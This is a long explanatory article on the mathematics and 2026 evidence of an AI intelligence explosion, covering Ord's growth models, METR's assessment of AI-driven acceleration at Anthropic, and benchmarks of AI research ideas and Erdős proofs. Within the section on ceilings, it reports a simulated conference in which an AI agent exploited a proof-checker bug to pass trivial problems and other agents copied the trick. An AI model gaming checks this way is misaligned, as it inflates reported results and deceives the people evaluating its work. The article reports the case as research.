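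Infinite capability in finite time becomes possible again if the rounds get shorter. Ord proves that this kind of growth, called singular, occurs exactly when the lengths of the rounds add up to a finite total and capability eventually passes every level. Exceeding one condition by a wide margin can't make up for missing the other.

Two of his examples show how strange the dividing line is. In the first, the nth round takes 1/n units of time and multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A reaches 2,048 after three rounds and has more than 600 digits after the fourth. Yet A is finite at every date, because the total time, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, grows without limit, so only finitely many rounds finish by any date. In the second, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 units and adds only 1/n to A. A million rounds add about 14, but this growth is singular, because the infinitely many rounds take only about 101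 units of time in total and their gains add up without limit.

Anyone who lived through both cases would find the non-singular one far more explosive. Knowing whether growth is singular is therefore little help in predicting what a machine could achieve by a particular date.

### A floor of one month

Suppose capability doubles in every round and the first five rounds take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months. If each round kept taking half as long as the one before, as in Solomonoff's sum, infinitely many would fit into 48 months. The table compares this case with one in which every round takes at least a month.

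| Round | Ends in month, if rounds keep halving | Ends in month, with a one-month floor | Capability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 24 | 2 |
| 2 | 36 | 36 | 4 |
| 3 | 42 | 42 | 8 |
| 4 | 45 | 45 | 16 |
| 5 | 46.5 | 46.5 | 32 |
| 6 | 47.25 | 47.5 | 64 |
| 7 | 47.63 | 48.5 | 128 |
| 17 | 47.9996 | 58.5 | 131,072 |

Capability is the same with or without the floor for almost four years. At month 48, it would be infinite without the floor and 64 times its starting level with it. Even with the floor, growth settles into one doubling a month, or about 4,000-fold a year, compared with about 41 percent a year during the first round.

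The size of the floor then matters more than its existence. If each round doubled capability and the floor were one week, capability would eventually grow by a factor of more than four quadrillion a year. If each round instead added a fixed amount, growth would eventually be linear. If the percentage gain kept rising from round to round, growth would overtake every exponential even with the floor.

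Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Finding a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips can take decades, and designing a better initial training process takes months. An agent can redesign the code around its own model in seconds, but he expects the gains from such short loops to run out quickly unless the rest of the system improves too.

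He suggests that governments might require the leading AI companies to report their generation times. The doubling time of capability would not be a substitute. If every round takes a month and the gains are 2-fold, 4-fold, 16-fold and so on, the doubling time falls from a month to half a month to a quarter of a month, and on towards zero. But the generation time is still a month, so capability can't reach infinity.

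A continuous equation with a delay gives a similar result. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, assumed that an improvement enlarges the AI workforce only after a fixed delay, such as the time needed to deploy it. They proved that any delay, however short, keeps the equation from reaching infinity in a finite time. With their illustrative values, which include returns to research (r) of about 1.39, the equation without a delay reaches infinity after about 17 months. With a delay of three months, the number of zeros in A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. The proof assumes that every improvement is delayed, so it doesn't cover a system in which some improvements take effect immediately.

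### Growth rates of 10, 20 and 30 percent

Ord considers a measure of AI capability that grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the month after. If capability follows the equation dA/dt = kA^p, a rising growth rate means that p is above 1 and that capability becomes infinite in finite time. If the growth rate instead keeps rising by 10 percentage points a month, capability is about 310 times its starting level after a year and about 81 million times after two years, but it remains finite at every later date.

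Capability can reach infinity at some date only if its growth rate rises without limit before then. A rate that rises by 10 percentage points a month is only 120 percent after a year. Three months of figures are too few to distinguish this pattern from one that starts the same way but reaches infinity at a finite date.

Even an ideal observer may need a long time to tell acceleration from steady exponential growth. Li and colleagues imagined an observer who sees every improvement arrive and must decide whether they come at a constant or increasing rate. With the same illustrative values, their formula implies that if each improvement doubles efficiency, the observer needs about eight improvements to keep the risk of error at 5 percent. By then, almost 90 percent of the expected time to infinity has passed. If each improvement raises efficiency by only 5 percent, the observer needs about 45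 improvements, but less than 60 percent of the time has passed by then.

This observer also knows the initial pace and how strong the acceleration would be. Real observers know neither, and they see research papers and product releases rather than a complete record of improvements. But they may have evidence that the model leaves out, such as how much of the research AI is doing.

### The choice of scale

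Whether growth looks fast or slow also depends on the scale. Chess ratings, for example, are logarithmic. A lead of 400 Elo points gives the stronger player odds of 10 to 1, so a program that gains a steady 40 points a year multiplies its odds against a fixed opponent by ten every decade.

Measuring log A instead of A can make accelerating growth look steady, but if A reaches infinity on some date, so does log A. Ord concludes that the choice of scale often determines whether progress is faster than exponential, but usually not whether it is singular.

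The exception is a scale with a maximum. Suppose a machine fails at 10 percent of its tasks, and this share falls by one percentage point a month.

| Month | Tasks done correctly | Average number of tasks per failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10 |
| 5 | 95% | 20 |
| 9 | 99% | 100 |
| 9.9 | 99.9% | 1,000 |
| 10 | 100% | infinite |

The right-hand column follows the growth equation exactly, with p = 2, although reliability rises at a steady pace. Ord compares this kind of infinity to the one at the event horizon in the early mathematics of black holes. Physicists took decades to establish that it came only from the choice of coordinates.

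He gives the same warning about METR's time horizon, which is roughly the length of task that an AI can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The horizon has grown exponentially or even faster in recent years. If it became infinite, AI could complete the kinds of tasks METR tests at any length. But the AI might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from few examples, so an infinite horizon would not amount to unlimited ideas.

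### Where growth could stop

Ord argues that an intelligence explosion could stop well before the limits of intelligence itself. Some discussions of self-improvement assume that it would end only at those limits, and treat the resulting machine as almost omniscient. Ord adds that explosions that begin with different systems may end at different levels, and he describes six kinds of ceiling.

The highest ceiling is the limit of intelligence itself. A perfect reasoner would still need experiments to learn facts that it couldn't deduce, and it could lose a game that it started with a heavy handicap. Its predictions of chaotic systems would also eventually fail. If small errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measurements ten times as precise extend the forecast by less than a week, no matter who makes it.

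Genewein and colleagues describe this limit with a theoretical agent called AIXI. It starts with every hypothesis about its surroundings that a computer could simulate, giving simpler ones more weight. It revises these weights after each observation and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No agent can do better on average across all the tasks a computer could simulate, when simpler tasks count for more. No computer can run AIXI, and simple approximations need rapidly growing amounts of computing power for successive equal gains. Even AIXI has to learn about its surroundings by acting and observing, so the best possible intelligence would still depend on evidence.

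Physical resources set another ceiling. Ord notes that our sun is one of about 200 billion stars in the galaxy. Expansion beyond the solar system would be slow. At a constant speed, the volume within reach grows with the cube of time, so reaching a thousand times the volume takes ten times as long. Genewein and colleagues add that physics limits how fast information can travel and how little energy a computation can use.

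Two lower ceilings come from the kind of technology in use. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may be much less intelligent than some other algorithm with the same computing power. A machine could get past either ceiling by inventing a different kind of hardware or algorithm, so the height of these ceilings depends partly on how inventive the machine already is.

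Training data could also put a ceiling on capability. The data that developers have, or could collect during an intelligence explosion, lack much of what people know but rarely put into words. Even a very intelligent system might have no way to learn certain skills.

The sixth possibility is that progress stalls even earlier because of a weakness in the AI that starts the process. Genewein and colleagues discuss two weaknesses that could cause this.

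One ceiling is that the system may be unable to form new concepts. They ask what a modern model could do if its training text contained only the science from before Newton, and they think it highly improbable that the model would reason its way to general relativity. A human scholar with the same books would presumably fail too, since people needed centuries of observations and better instruments to get there. So the thought experiment is stronger evidence that new concepts require contact with the world than that machines in particular can't form them.

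The other weakness is how developers judge improvement. When an AI surpasses everyone who could grade its work, its developers need another way to tell whether a change is an improvement, or the loop may reward the wrong changes. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated conference at which AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. Other agents copied the trick, which increased the number of accepted proofs without producing more mathematics. Some agents objected and tried to alert the organisers.

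### From faster growth to a plateau

Ord combines the minimum time a round can take with the ceiling on capability to get a sequence of four phases. Progress is exponential at first, at the pace that human researchers set. As AI does more of the research, the rounds get shorter and the growth rate rises, so progress is temporarily faster than exponential. Once the rounds can't get much shorter, growth settles into a much steeper exponential. Finally, capability approaches its ceiling and levels off.

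The steep exponential phase could be brief. In the example with a one-month floor, capability has doubled five times by month 46.5. If the ceiling is a million times the starting level, about 15 doublings remain, which take about 15 months if we ignore the slowdown near the top. Raising the ceiling another thousandfold adds only ten months. If the ceiling is ten times the starting level, capability levels off in the fourth round, before the floor has any effect.

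Ord's phases assume that each round multiplies capability by a constant factor until the ceiling comes near. If improvements to AI get harder to find faster than the AI researchers get better, each round's gain will be smaller than the last, and the steep exponential growth may never appear. The phases are therefore a plausible shape for an explosion rather than a forecast.

### Why the ceiling could be far above us

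None of the physical or logical limits lies at the human level. Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if we count groups of AI systems as well as individual ones. Unlike a human brain, software can run faster on better computers and hold far more in working memory.

A system can greatly outperform people even if it is far from perfect, because good approximations are often enough. Genewein and colleagues point out that no computer will ever play provably perfect chess, yet chess programs beat every human player.

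Even if each AI stopped improving at the level of an ordinary person, the number of AI systems could keep growing. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year chips give about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, spending on them grows 2.5-fold, and algorithms become three times as efficient. Together, these trends raise effective compute at least tenfold a year. After ten years at that rate, there would be enough to replace each AI running today with more copies than there are people. If spending stopped growing, the cost of a fixed task would still fall at least fourfold a year, so a task that needs $1 billion of computing today would need less than $1,000 of computing in ten years.

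These figures assume recent trends continue for a decade, although shortages of compute, data or money could end those trends sooner. Human groups achieve more than their members could alone partly because the members know different things. Genewein and colleagues leave open how much near-identical AI systems would gain from working together.

They are more confident that the growing difficulty of research would slow progress only slightly. Sustaining Moore's law came to require 18 times as many researchers, but a company could start about 20 times as many AI researchers within hours by giving them priority on its computers, or within weeks by installing more computers. This is a good answer for chips, where the 18-fold increase was enough for about 20 doublings, but a weaker one for the economy as a whole, where it would be enough for fewer than one and a half doublings of technology.

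Experiments on the physical world are harder to speed up. Cell cultures take time to grow, and simulations of living organisms or whole economies aren't accurate enough to replace observation. Genewein and colleagues warn that if machines have to check new concepts against reality, the loop may advance at the speed of experimental science rather than computers. A machine could then have a ceiling far above human ability and still take a very long time to reach it.

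## 2026: How strong the loop is inside AI companies

In 2026 AI companies began to publish figures on how much their own models contribute to AI research, so the loop's present strength can be roughly estimated. In September, Cunningham and colleagues combined some of these figures with older measurements and concluded that the loop was still too weak for self-sustaining acceleration, though it seemed to be getting stronger. In November, METR concluded from an 11-week examination of Anthropic's internal data that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI. Both conclusions can be true, because a loop can double the pace of progress and still be too weak to sustain acceleration by itself.

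### Three numbers to multiply

The calculation again multiplies elasticities around the loop, with human researchers, AI researchers and experimental compute combined into a single quantity called research effort. Acceleration sustains itself if

returns to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

Cunningham and colleagues put the returns to research, r, at 1, meaning that tripling research effort triples algorithmic efficiency. They reason that efficiency, the staff of the leading companies and the world's stock of AI chips have all roughly tripled each year.

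They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single score for a model's performance on many benchmarks. Models score about 4.5 points higher for each doubling of training compute. If doubling algorithmic efficiency is as good as doubling compute, it also adds about 4.5 points. The formula uses natural logarithms, so the response is about 6.5 points per log unit.

Hardly any data exist on the remaining factor, how much research effort rises with capability, so Cunningham and colleagues calculate how large it would have to be for the loop to sustain itself. The answer is 1 / (1 × 6.5), or about 0.15, which means that one more ECI point must raise research effort by about 15 percent. One doubling of efficiency adds 4.5 points, which at that rate is enough to double research effort, and with r at 1, the next doubling of efficiency requires twice the effort. Claude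 Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so to meet this threshold, switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

To see how close the real figure is, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more. At the time of the older model, studies had not established that AI made engineers faster at all. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold uplift in the system card (the technical report that accompanies a new model) for Claude Mythos Preview. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent a point, and the product is

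1 × 0.087 × 6.5 = 0.56

The loop would therefore have to be about 1.8 times as strong to sustain an acceleration. The same 16 points would have had to come with an almost twelvefold uplift instead of a fourfold one.

### Which inputs are guesses

Two of the nine economists behind the calculation, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, work at METR. In a METR note, they call the calibration "very loose" and describe it as a first draft. The link they consider most uncertain is the effect of more capable models on the rate of algorithmic progress.

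The 9 percent is mostly a guess. It assumes that employees' self-reported uplift was a real gain in research effort and that AI was no help in February 2025. The survey also comes from the system card for Mythos Preview, while the 16 points belong to Opus 4.8.

The response of 6.5 has the best support because it is based on many models' scores. But it depends on the assumption that better algorithms help equally at every scale, and Gundlach and colleagues found that many of them help far more in large training runs.

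The value of 1 for the returns to research relies on several assumptions. To calculate the growth of research effort properly, we would need to know how much each company spends on people, experiments and running AI researchers, but the companies don't publish this. Estimates of algorithmic progress also vary widely. The table uses four of the growth rates that Cunningham and colleagues list and keeps the rest of the calculation fixed.

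| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Returns to research | Gain in effort needed per ECI point | Product with a fourfold uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (initial training, small models) | 0.37 | 42% | 0.21 |
| 2.5-fold (initial training, largest models) | 0.83 | 18% | 0.47 |
| 3-fold (the value they chose) | 1 | 15% | 0.56 |
| 10-fold (all stages of development) | 2.1 | 7% | 1.18 |

With the highest estimate, the loop would already be above the threshold. So the conclusion that it is too weak depends on both which measure of algorithmic progress is right and how much AI helps researchers.

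### Why Naam's estimate is lower

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, a guest essay for the blog Noahpinion, he estimates that the loop would need to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, which implies a current product between 0.1 and 0.2.

His chart of the loop's strength cites what appears to be the same Elasticity Institute model, so the gap presumably comes from the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis favours a strong loop in two ways. They say the fourfold uplift is very likely an overestimate, and that a gain in people's productivity raises total research effort by less, because research also needs things other than labour.

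Correcting for both brings the product into Naam's range. If labour accounts for half of research effort and experiments for the other half, a fourfold gain in labour only doubles the effort, and the product falls from 0.56 to 0.28. If the uplift was also twofold instead of fourfold, the product falls to 0.14, and the loop would have to be about seven times as strong to reach 1. Neither correction is extreme, so 0.56 is better read as a high estimate for the period up to Opus 4.8, at least if efficiency grows threefold a year.

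### What people report and what trials find

The best reason to distrust reported productivity gains from AI is a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025 with experienced open-source developers. Their tasks took 19 percent longer when they could use AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent). Yet METR noted in a progress report later that year that the developers believed AI was making them faster.

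METR (2026) repeated the experiment with later tools. Developers from the original group now needed 18 percent less time with AI, and newly recruited ones 4 percent less, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR thinks AI probably did speed up developers by then. The developers and tasks that dropped out of the experiment may have been the ones AI helped most, so the results could greatly underestimate the speedup.

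Even taken at face value, an 18 percent saving in time means only 22 percent more work per hour. This is far less than a fourfold uplift, but the models Anthropic's staff used in 2026 were much stronger, and research at an AI company is different from maintaining established software. The trial is better evidence that people misjudge their own speed than it is of how much AI speeds up work today.

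Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, asking separately how much AI had increased their speed and the value of what they produced. The median answers were threefold for speed but only 1.4-fold to twofold for value. A researcher who builds a chart in ten minutes instead of an hour has worked six times as fast, but the gain in value is much smaller if the chart wasn't worth an hour. The formula requires the gain in value, but many informal polls measure speed.

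In May 2026, METR reviewed the section on automated research in one of Anthropic's risk reports. It found that the company's employee survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and earlier research had shown that people calibrate such answers poorly. METR added that Anthropic's argument did not account for the possibility of a large acceleration before full automation.

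By October, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model put their uplift at about 12-fold on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That was twice what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months before. If these answers were accurate, the doubling alone would meet the 15 percent threshold, provided the newer model scored no more than about 4.5 ECI points above Mythos 5. But the answers came from informal polls on the company's Slack. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered them very weak evidence, because people had answered with little effort and a gain for individuals doesn't produce an equal gain for the company.

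### Code, compute and research that Claude leads

Companies also publish figures from their own records. These avoid errors in self-perception, but the companies choose what to count, and outsiders can't check the results.

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day into its shared programs as they had between 2021 and 2024. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR argues from this that coding agents alone more than double researchers' productivity. He assumes that a line of code is as useful as it was before 2025, and notes that others at METR disagree with him.

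In a simple model where coding and other work contribute equally to a researcher's output, and neither can fully replace the other, eight times as much code gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output. If coding contributes only a third, output doubles. But if AI writes twice as many lines as a person would for the same job, useful code increases only fourfold, and output rises to 2 times in the first case and about 1.6 times in the second. Code that nobody would have bothered to write before lowers these gains further.

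Anthropic's September post on measuring the pace of AI development comes closer to what the formula requires. Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Claude did this work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who led what. The increase is striking even if the ratings are rough. But suppose Claude took over 26 percent of the work without using any human time and gave no help with the rest. People would then have to do only 74 percent of each project, so they could get through 35 percent more research than before. Most of any larger gain must come from AI that assists people with work they still lead.

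OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run code-writing models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. A share can't exceed 100 percent, so it must have started at 1 percent or less. The increase suggests that OpenAI's researchers find these models far more useful than before, since the same chips could have run experiments. But it doesn't measure how much the company gains from the models' work.

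Such a rapid increase could even be evidence against the loop. If inference averaged 5 percent of research spending over those six months, total research effort would have grown about 40 percent faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume. If algorithmic efficiency had also kept improving only at its old pace, the returns to research would be about 0.7 instead of 1, and each ECI point would have to raise research effort by 22 percent. Naam reads OpenAI's data as a sign that the loop is weak, and suggests that companies may need better AI just to maintain their present pace. Whether he is right depends on whether algorithms have improved faster since the agents arrived.

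### METR's examination of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses data that no outsider had seen. From 12 August to 29 October, METR studied benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, and spending on AI agents. It also held about 15 interviews with key staff.

Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, measured on the company's own version of the ECI (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true factor were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

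METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. It attributes "a majority" of the current acceleration to AI, though it thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. Infobae reports that METR puts AI's share at about 80 percent but considers this number very uncertain. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, the pace would have risen by only 20 percent without AI.

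Outsiders can't check how METR arrived at this attribution. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who agreed with many of the conclusions and accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

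The public therefore has a trend in benchmark scores, plus METR's word that evidence the public cannot see points to AI as the main cause. METR's word deserves some weight because it accepts no payment from AI companies for its work, although they give it access to their models. It has also criticized Anthropic, finding that the company's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

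The benchmark trend may exaggerate the real improvement because the index covers tasks that are easy to check. METR also warns that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison.

### From 1.5 to 1.9 in six weeks

Anthropic's own estimates were lower than METR's 1.9. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before METR's assessment. It estimated 1.7 in the card for Haiku 5.5. METR says its figure is higher than 1.7 because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

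These numbers conflict less than they seem to. "At least 1.5" is a lower bound, and METR's confidence interval includes 1.5, 1.7 and 1.9. But the choice of models matters, because a few strong ones at the end of a short series can change its slope considerably. Mowshowitz thinks someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same pace. That argument is much harder to defend when the internal models are included. Naam, who wrote before METR published its assessment, saw no signs of acceleration.

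The difference between 1.7 and 2 also matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which defines a threshold of "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Ajeya Cotra (2026) summarises the threshold as two conditions in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. First, overall progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, or the company must expect it to be. Second, AI must plausibly be the cause. Anthropic wrote in the documents for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, believes the company has already crossed it.

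METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, but agrees with the company that the risk of a catastrophe from those models was low. Whether they had crossed it depends partly on the baseline. METR compares recent progress with an average since March 2024, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate. If Anthropic once sustained a pace 20 percent above that average, twice the average would be only 1.7 times the fastest rate.

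### A doubling from a loop below the threshold

METR's finding doesn't show that the loop has become self-sustaining, which would require progress to keep speeding up with no growth in compute or staff.

A loop below the threshold multiplies whatever progress the outside inputs produce. Suppose that more people and more chips would by themselves bring one unit of progress a year. If the product of the three factors is 0.56, that unit brings another 0.56 through the loop, which brings another 0.31, and so on:

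1 + 0.56 + 0.31 + 0.18 + … ≈ 2.3

Progress would eventually settle at 2.3 times its pace without the loop. The factor is 1 / (1 − product), as long as the elasticities stay constant and the outside inputs keep growing at their old rates.

| Product | Eventual pace compared with no loop |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times |
| 0.2 | 1.25 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.56 | 2.3 times |
| 0.67 | 3 times |
| 0.9 | 10 times |
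| 1 or more | no steady pace |

So a doubling is about what we should expect from a loop as strong as Cunningham and colleagues calculated. It fits less well with Naam's range, in which AI would eventually make progress only 11 to 25 percent faster. The table also shows that the pace becomes more sensitive to the product near the threshold. Raising the product from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the pace, while raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 hardly changes it.

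However, one year of data can't establish the product. The loop needs time to reach its eventual pace, so a doubling after one year may be an early stage of something faster. A sudden improvement in coding agents could also double the pace for a while, even if the loop is weak, and progress would then slow as the easy discoveries ran out. Another year or two of data would help separate these cases, especially if companies also reported how fast their compute and staff had grown.

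### How much faster researchers would have to work

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled overall progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Suppose algorithms and training compute each used to contribute one unit of progress. For the total to rise from two units to four while compute still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three. She estimates that algorithmic progress is now two to three times as fast as it was.

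Algorithmic progress also needs experiments. If labour and experimental compute are equally important and σ is 1, progress rises with the square root of labour, so labour must have increased four- to ninefold. Because discoveries also get harder to find, Cotra estimates an uplift of perhaps tenfold today, though she calls this very uncertain. She compares it to every researcher at Anthropic living through ten days for each day that passes outside.

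Her result is close to the 12-fold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. If labour accounted for two thirds of research effort instead of half, tripling algorithmic progress would take only five times as much labour. If σ were 0.5, no amount of extra labour could triple progress with the same experiments, so either σ is higher or something else contributed to the acceleration. METR also considers the staff poll very weak evidence.

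If Cotra is right, the workforce has in effect already grown about tenfold, and capability has improved about twice as fast as a result. That would be a very large gain for the company, but a fairly low return on so much extra labour.

### What the participants expect

People who accept METR's finding still disagree about what follows from it. Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Cotra makes a similar calculation for superintelligence if the acceleration compounds, and also calls it naive. Both extrapolations require the loop to keep getting stronger. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress within 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the examination, and it is not confident in its current view. Staff it interviewed said AI speeds up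 research mainly by assisting people, though METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

Forecasters had mostly expected less. In a METR study from August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20 percent that the growth of effective compute would triple by 2029, and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) gave 8 percent. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's central estimate is well above his range but below a tripling.

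Leaders of the AI companies take the possibility of an explosion seriously. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, along with the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, co-wrote the September paper by Chan and colleagues, which judged an explosion driven by software possible. In May, Clark had estimated a 60 percent chance that an AI could build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry", and called on companies to slow how fast they improve their models. Company leaders know more than outsiders about what their models can do, but they also run businesses whose value depends on rapid progress. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR published its assessment.

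Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve itself, and he expects extremely rapid progress compared with almost any other technology. He doubts only that this self-improvement will lead to a sudden explosion soon, and he acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. The blog's author, introducing the essay, called himself agnostic and questioned how much the dispute matters in practice. He expects the AI of 2040 to "look godlike" even without an explosion.

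## 2024 to 2026: Whether gains carry over to ideas in other fields

METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but most research is not well specified. A biologist who wants to slow ageing has no program that can score each idea within minutes. An AI could therefore become much better at AI research and still have few useful ideas about ageing.

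### How AI research could speed up alone

In the models of Cunningham and colleagues, rising algorithmic efficiency improves both narrow AI capabilities and broad ones, which are useful across the economy, but only the narrow ones feed back into AI research. Efficiency could accelerate even as improvement in broad capabilities slowed, if each gain in efficiency improved them less than the last.

The growth rate of broad capabilities is the growth rate of efficiency multiplied by their elasticity with respect to efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues use the term "superelasticity" for the percentage change in this elasticity when efficiency rises by one percent. Broad capabilities accelerate only if

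strength of the research loop + superelasticity > 1

Suppose the loop has a strength of 1.2, so efficiency growth accelerates, but the superelasticity is −0.3. The sum is 0.9, which is below 1, so growth in broad capabilities slows. After efficiency doubles ten times, it is about 1,000 times its starting level and growing four times as fast as at the start. If a 1% gain in efficiency initially raised broad capabilities by 1%, they are now only about 18 times their starting level and growing half as fast. They would level off at 28 times their starting level even if efficiency rose without limit.

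These numbers are invented, but Cunningham and colleagues give a reason the elasticity might fall. Computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimisation tasks, so ordinary scaling may be enough to make AI better than people at improving algorithms. In other practical fields, a shortage of data could keep AI from surpassing people.

They also think the acceleration could extend beyond AI research to other tasks whose answers are easy to check, including much of mathematics and programming. Progress would be "exceptionally jagged", very rapid on some tasks and minimal on others, so a mathematician might benefit from recursive self-improvement long before a biologist.

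The elasticity could also rise, and whether the gains spread depends partly on what automated researchers discover. If they found a way to make models learn from as few examples as people need, the fields with the least data would gain the most.

### Promising ideas and finished papers

In most fields, nobody can check an idea without carrying it out, so people judge proposals by how promising they look. Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford University tested AI by this standard in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024). They asked 49 researchers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to propose new ways of prompting language models, using the same set of topics. Another group of researchers rated the proposals without knowing which came from the AI. On a ten-point scale for novelty, the AI's ideas averaged about 5.6 and the human ideas about 4.8.

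The human ideas were probably not the researchers' best, since most of the researchers came up with theirs on the spot. The AI also repeated itself. Si and colleagues had it generate 4,000 ideas on each topic, and only about 200 were distinct. In Kortum's model of research as repeated draws from a pool, these would count as roughly 200 draws rather than 4,000.

Chan and colleagues estimate that one company's computers could do the work of 20 million researchers. If copies of one model with similar instructions did that work, many of them might propose the same ideas. The company could get more variety by using different models or giving each copy different papers to read, but could not assume that variety would grow in proportion to the number of copies.

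Si, Hashimoto and Yang then tested whether the ideas worked, in *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025). They randomly assigned ideas to 43 researchers, who each spent more than 100 hours carrying one out and wrote a short paper about it. Reviewers again did not know where the ideas came from. Scores fell more for the AI's ideas than for the human ideas on every measure, including novelty, and the AI's lead disappeared. The human ideas now averaged higher on several measures, although 43 projects are too few to establish that they were better.

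An idea that looks new on paper can thus turn out to be wrong, trivial or not very new when somebody tries it. Both studies used a model that is now far out of date, and both were about AI research, so they are weak evidence about what today's models could contribute to biology. But Kirgis and colleagues saw a similar pattern in July 2026 with much stronger models, which started from good ideas but produced papers that the reviewers rejected.

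### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics suits AI much better because a computer can check a complete proof. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, checks every step of a proof written in it. An AI can therefore practise on millions of problems without anyone having to guess how promising its solutions are.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports the clearest test so far. About 650 of the problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed were still open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the main list of them, picked 68 that he considered especially significant and difficult. Epoch AI gave five models one attempt at each, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models, including Claude Fable 5.1, solved none.

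The score may underestimate Astra, because it had to write its proofs in Lean as well as find them. For an earlier AI solution to a different Erdős problem, the ordinary proof was 18 pages, while the Lean version was 1.2 million lines. Most of the extra length came from a deep result that could be cited in the paper but had to be proved from scratch in Lean.

Epoch AI also let Astra try again, usually with more money. Across all attempts, it solved five of the 68 problems, at a total cost of more than $220,000. It succeeded in 14 of its 20 attempts at those five, but failed in all 172 attempts at the other 63. With even a 1 in 20 chance each time, it would have solved eight or nine on average in those 172 attempts. Repeated attempts therefore added little, because most of the problems were too hard for Astra at those budgets. Cunningham and Shetty's robot likewise gains almost nothing from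 a second search of the branches it can reach.

A stronger model solved many more of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, and that many of the solutions came from a large set of proofs OpenAI published that month. At least a dozen of the problems that Astra failed to solve in Epoch AI's tests were therefore solvable. OpenAI may have spent far more on each problem than Epoch AI did, so the difference between the models could be smaller than it looks.

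### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

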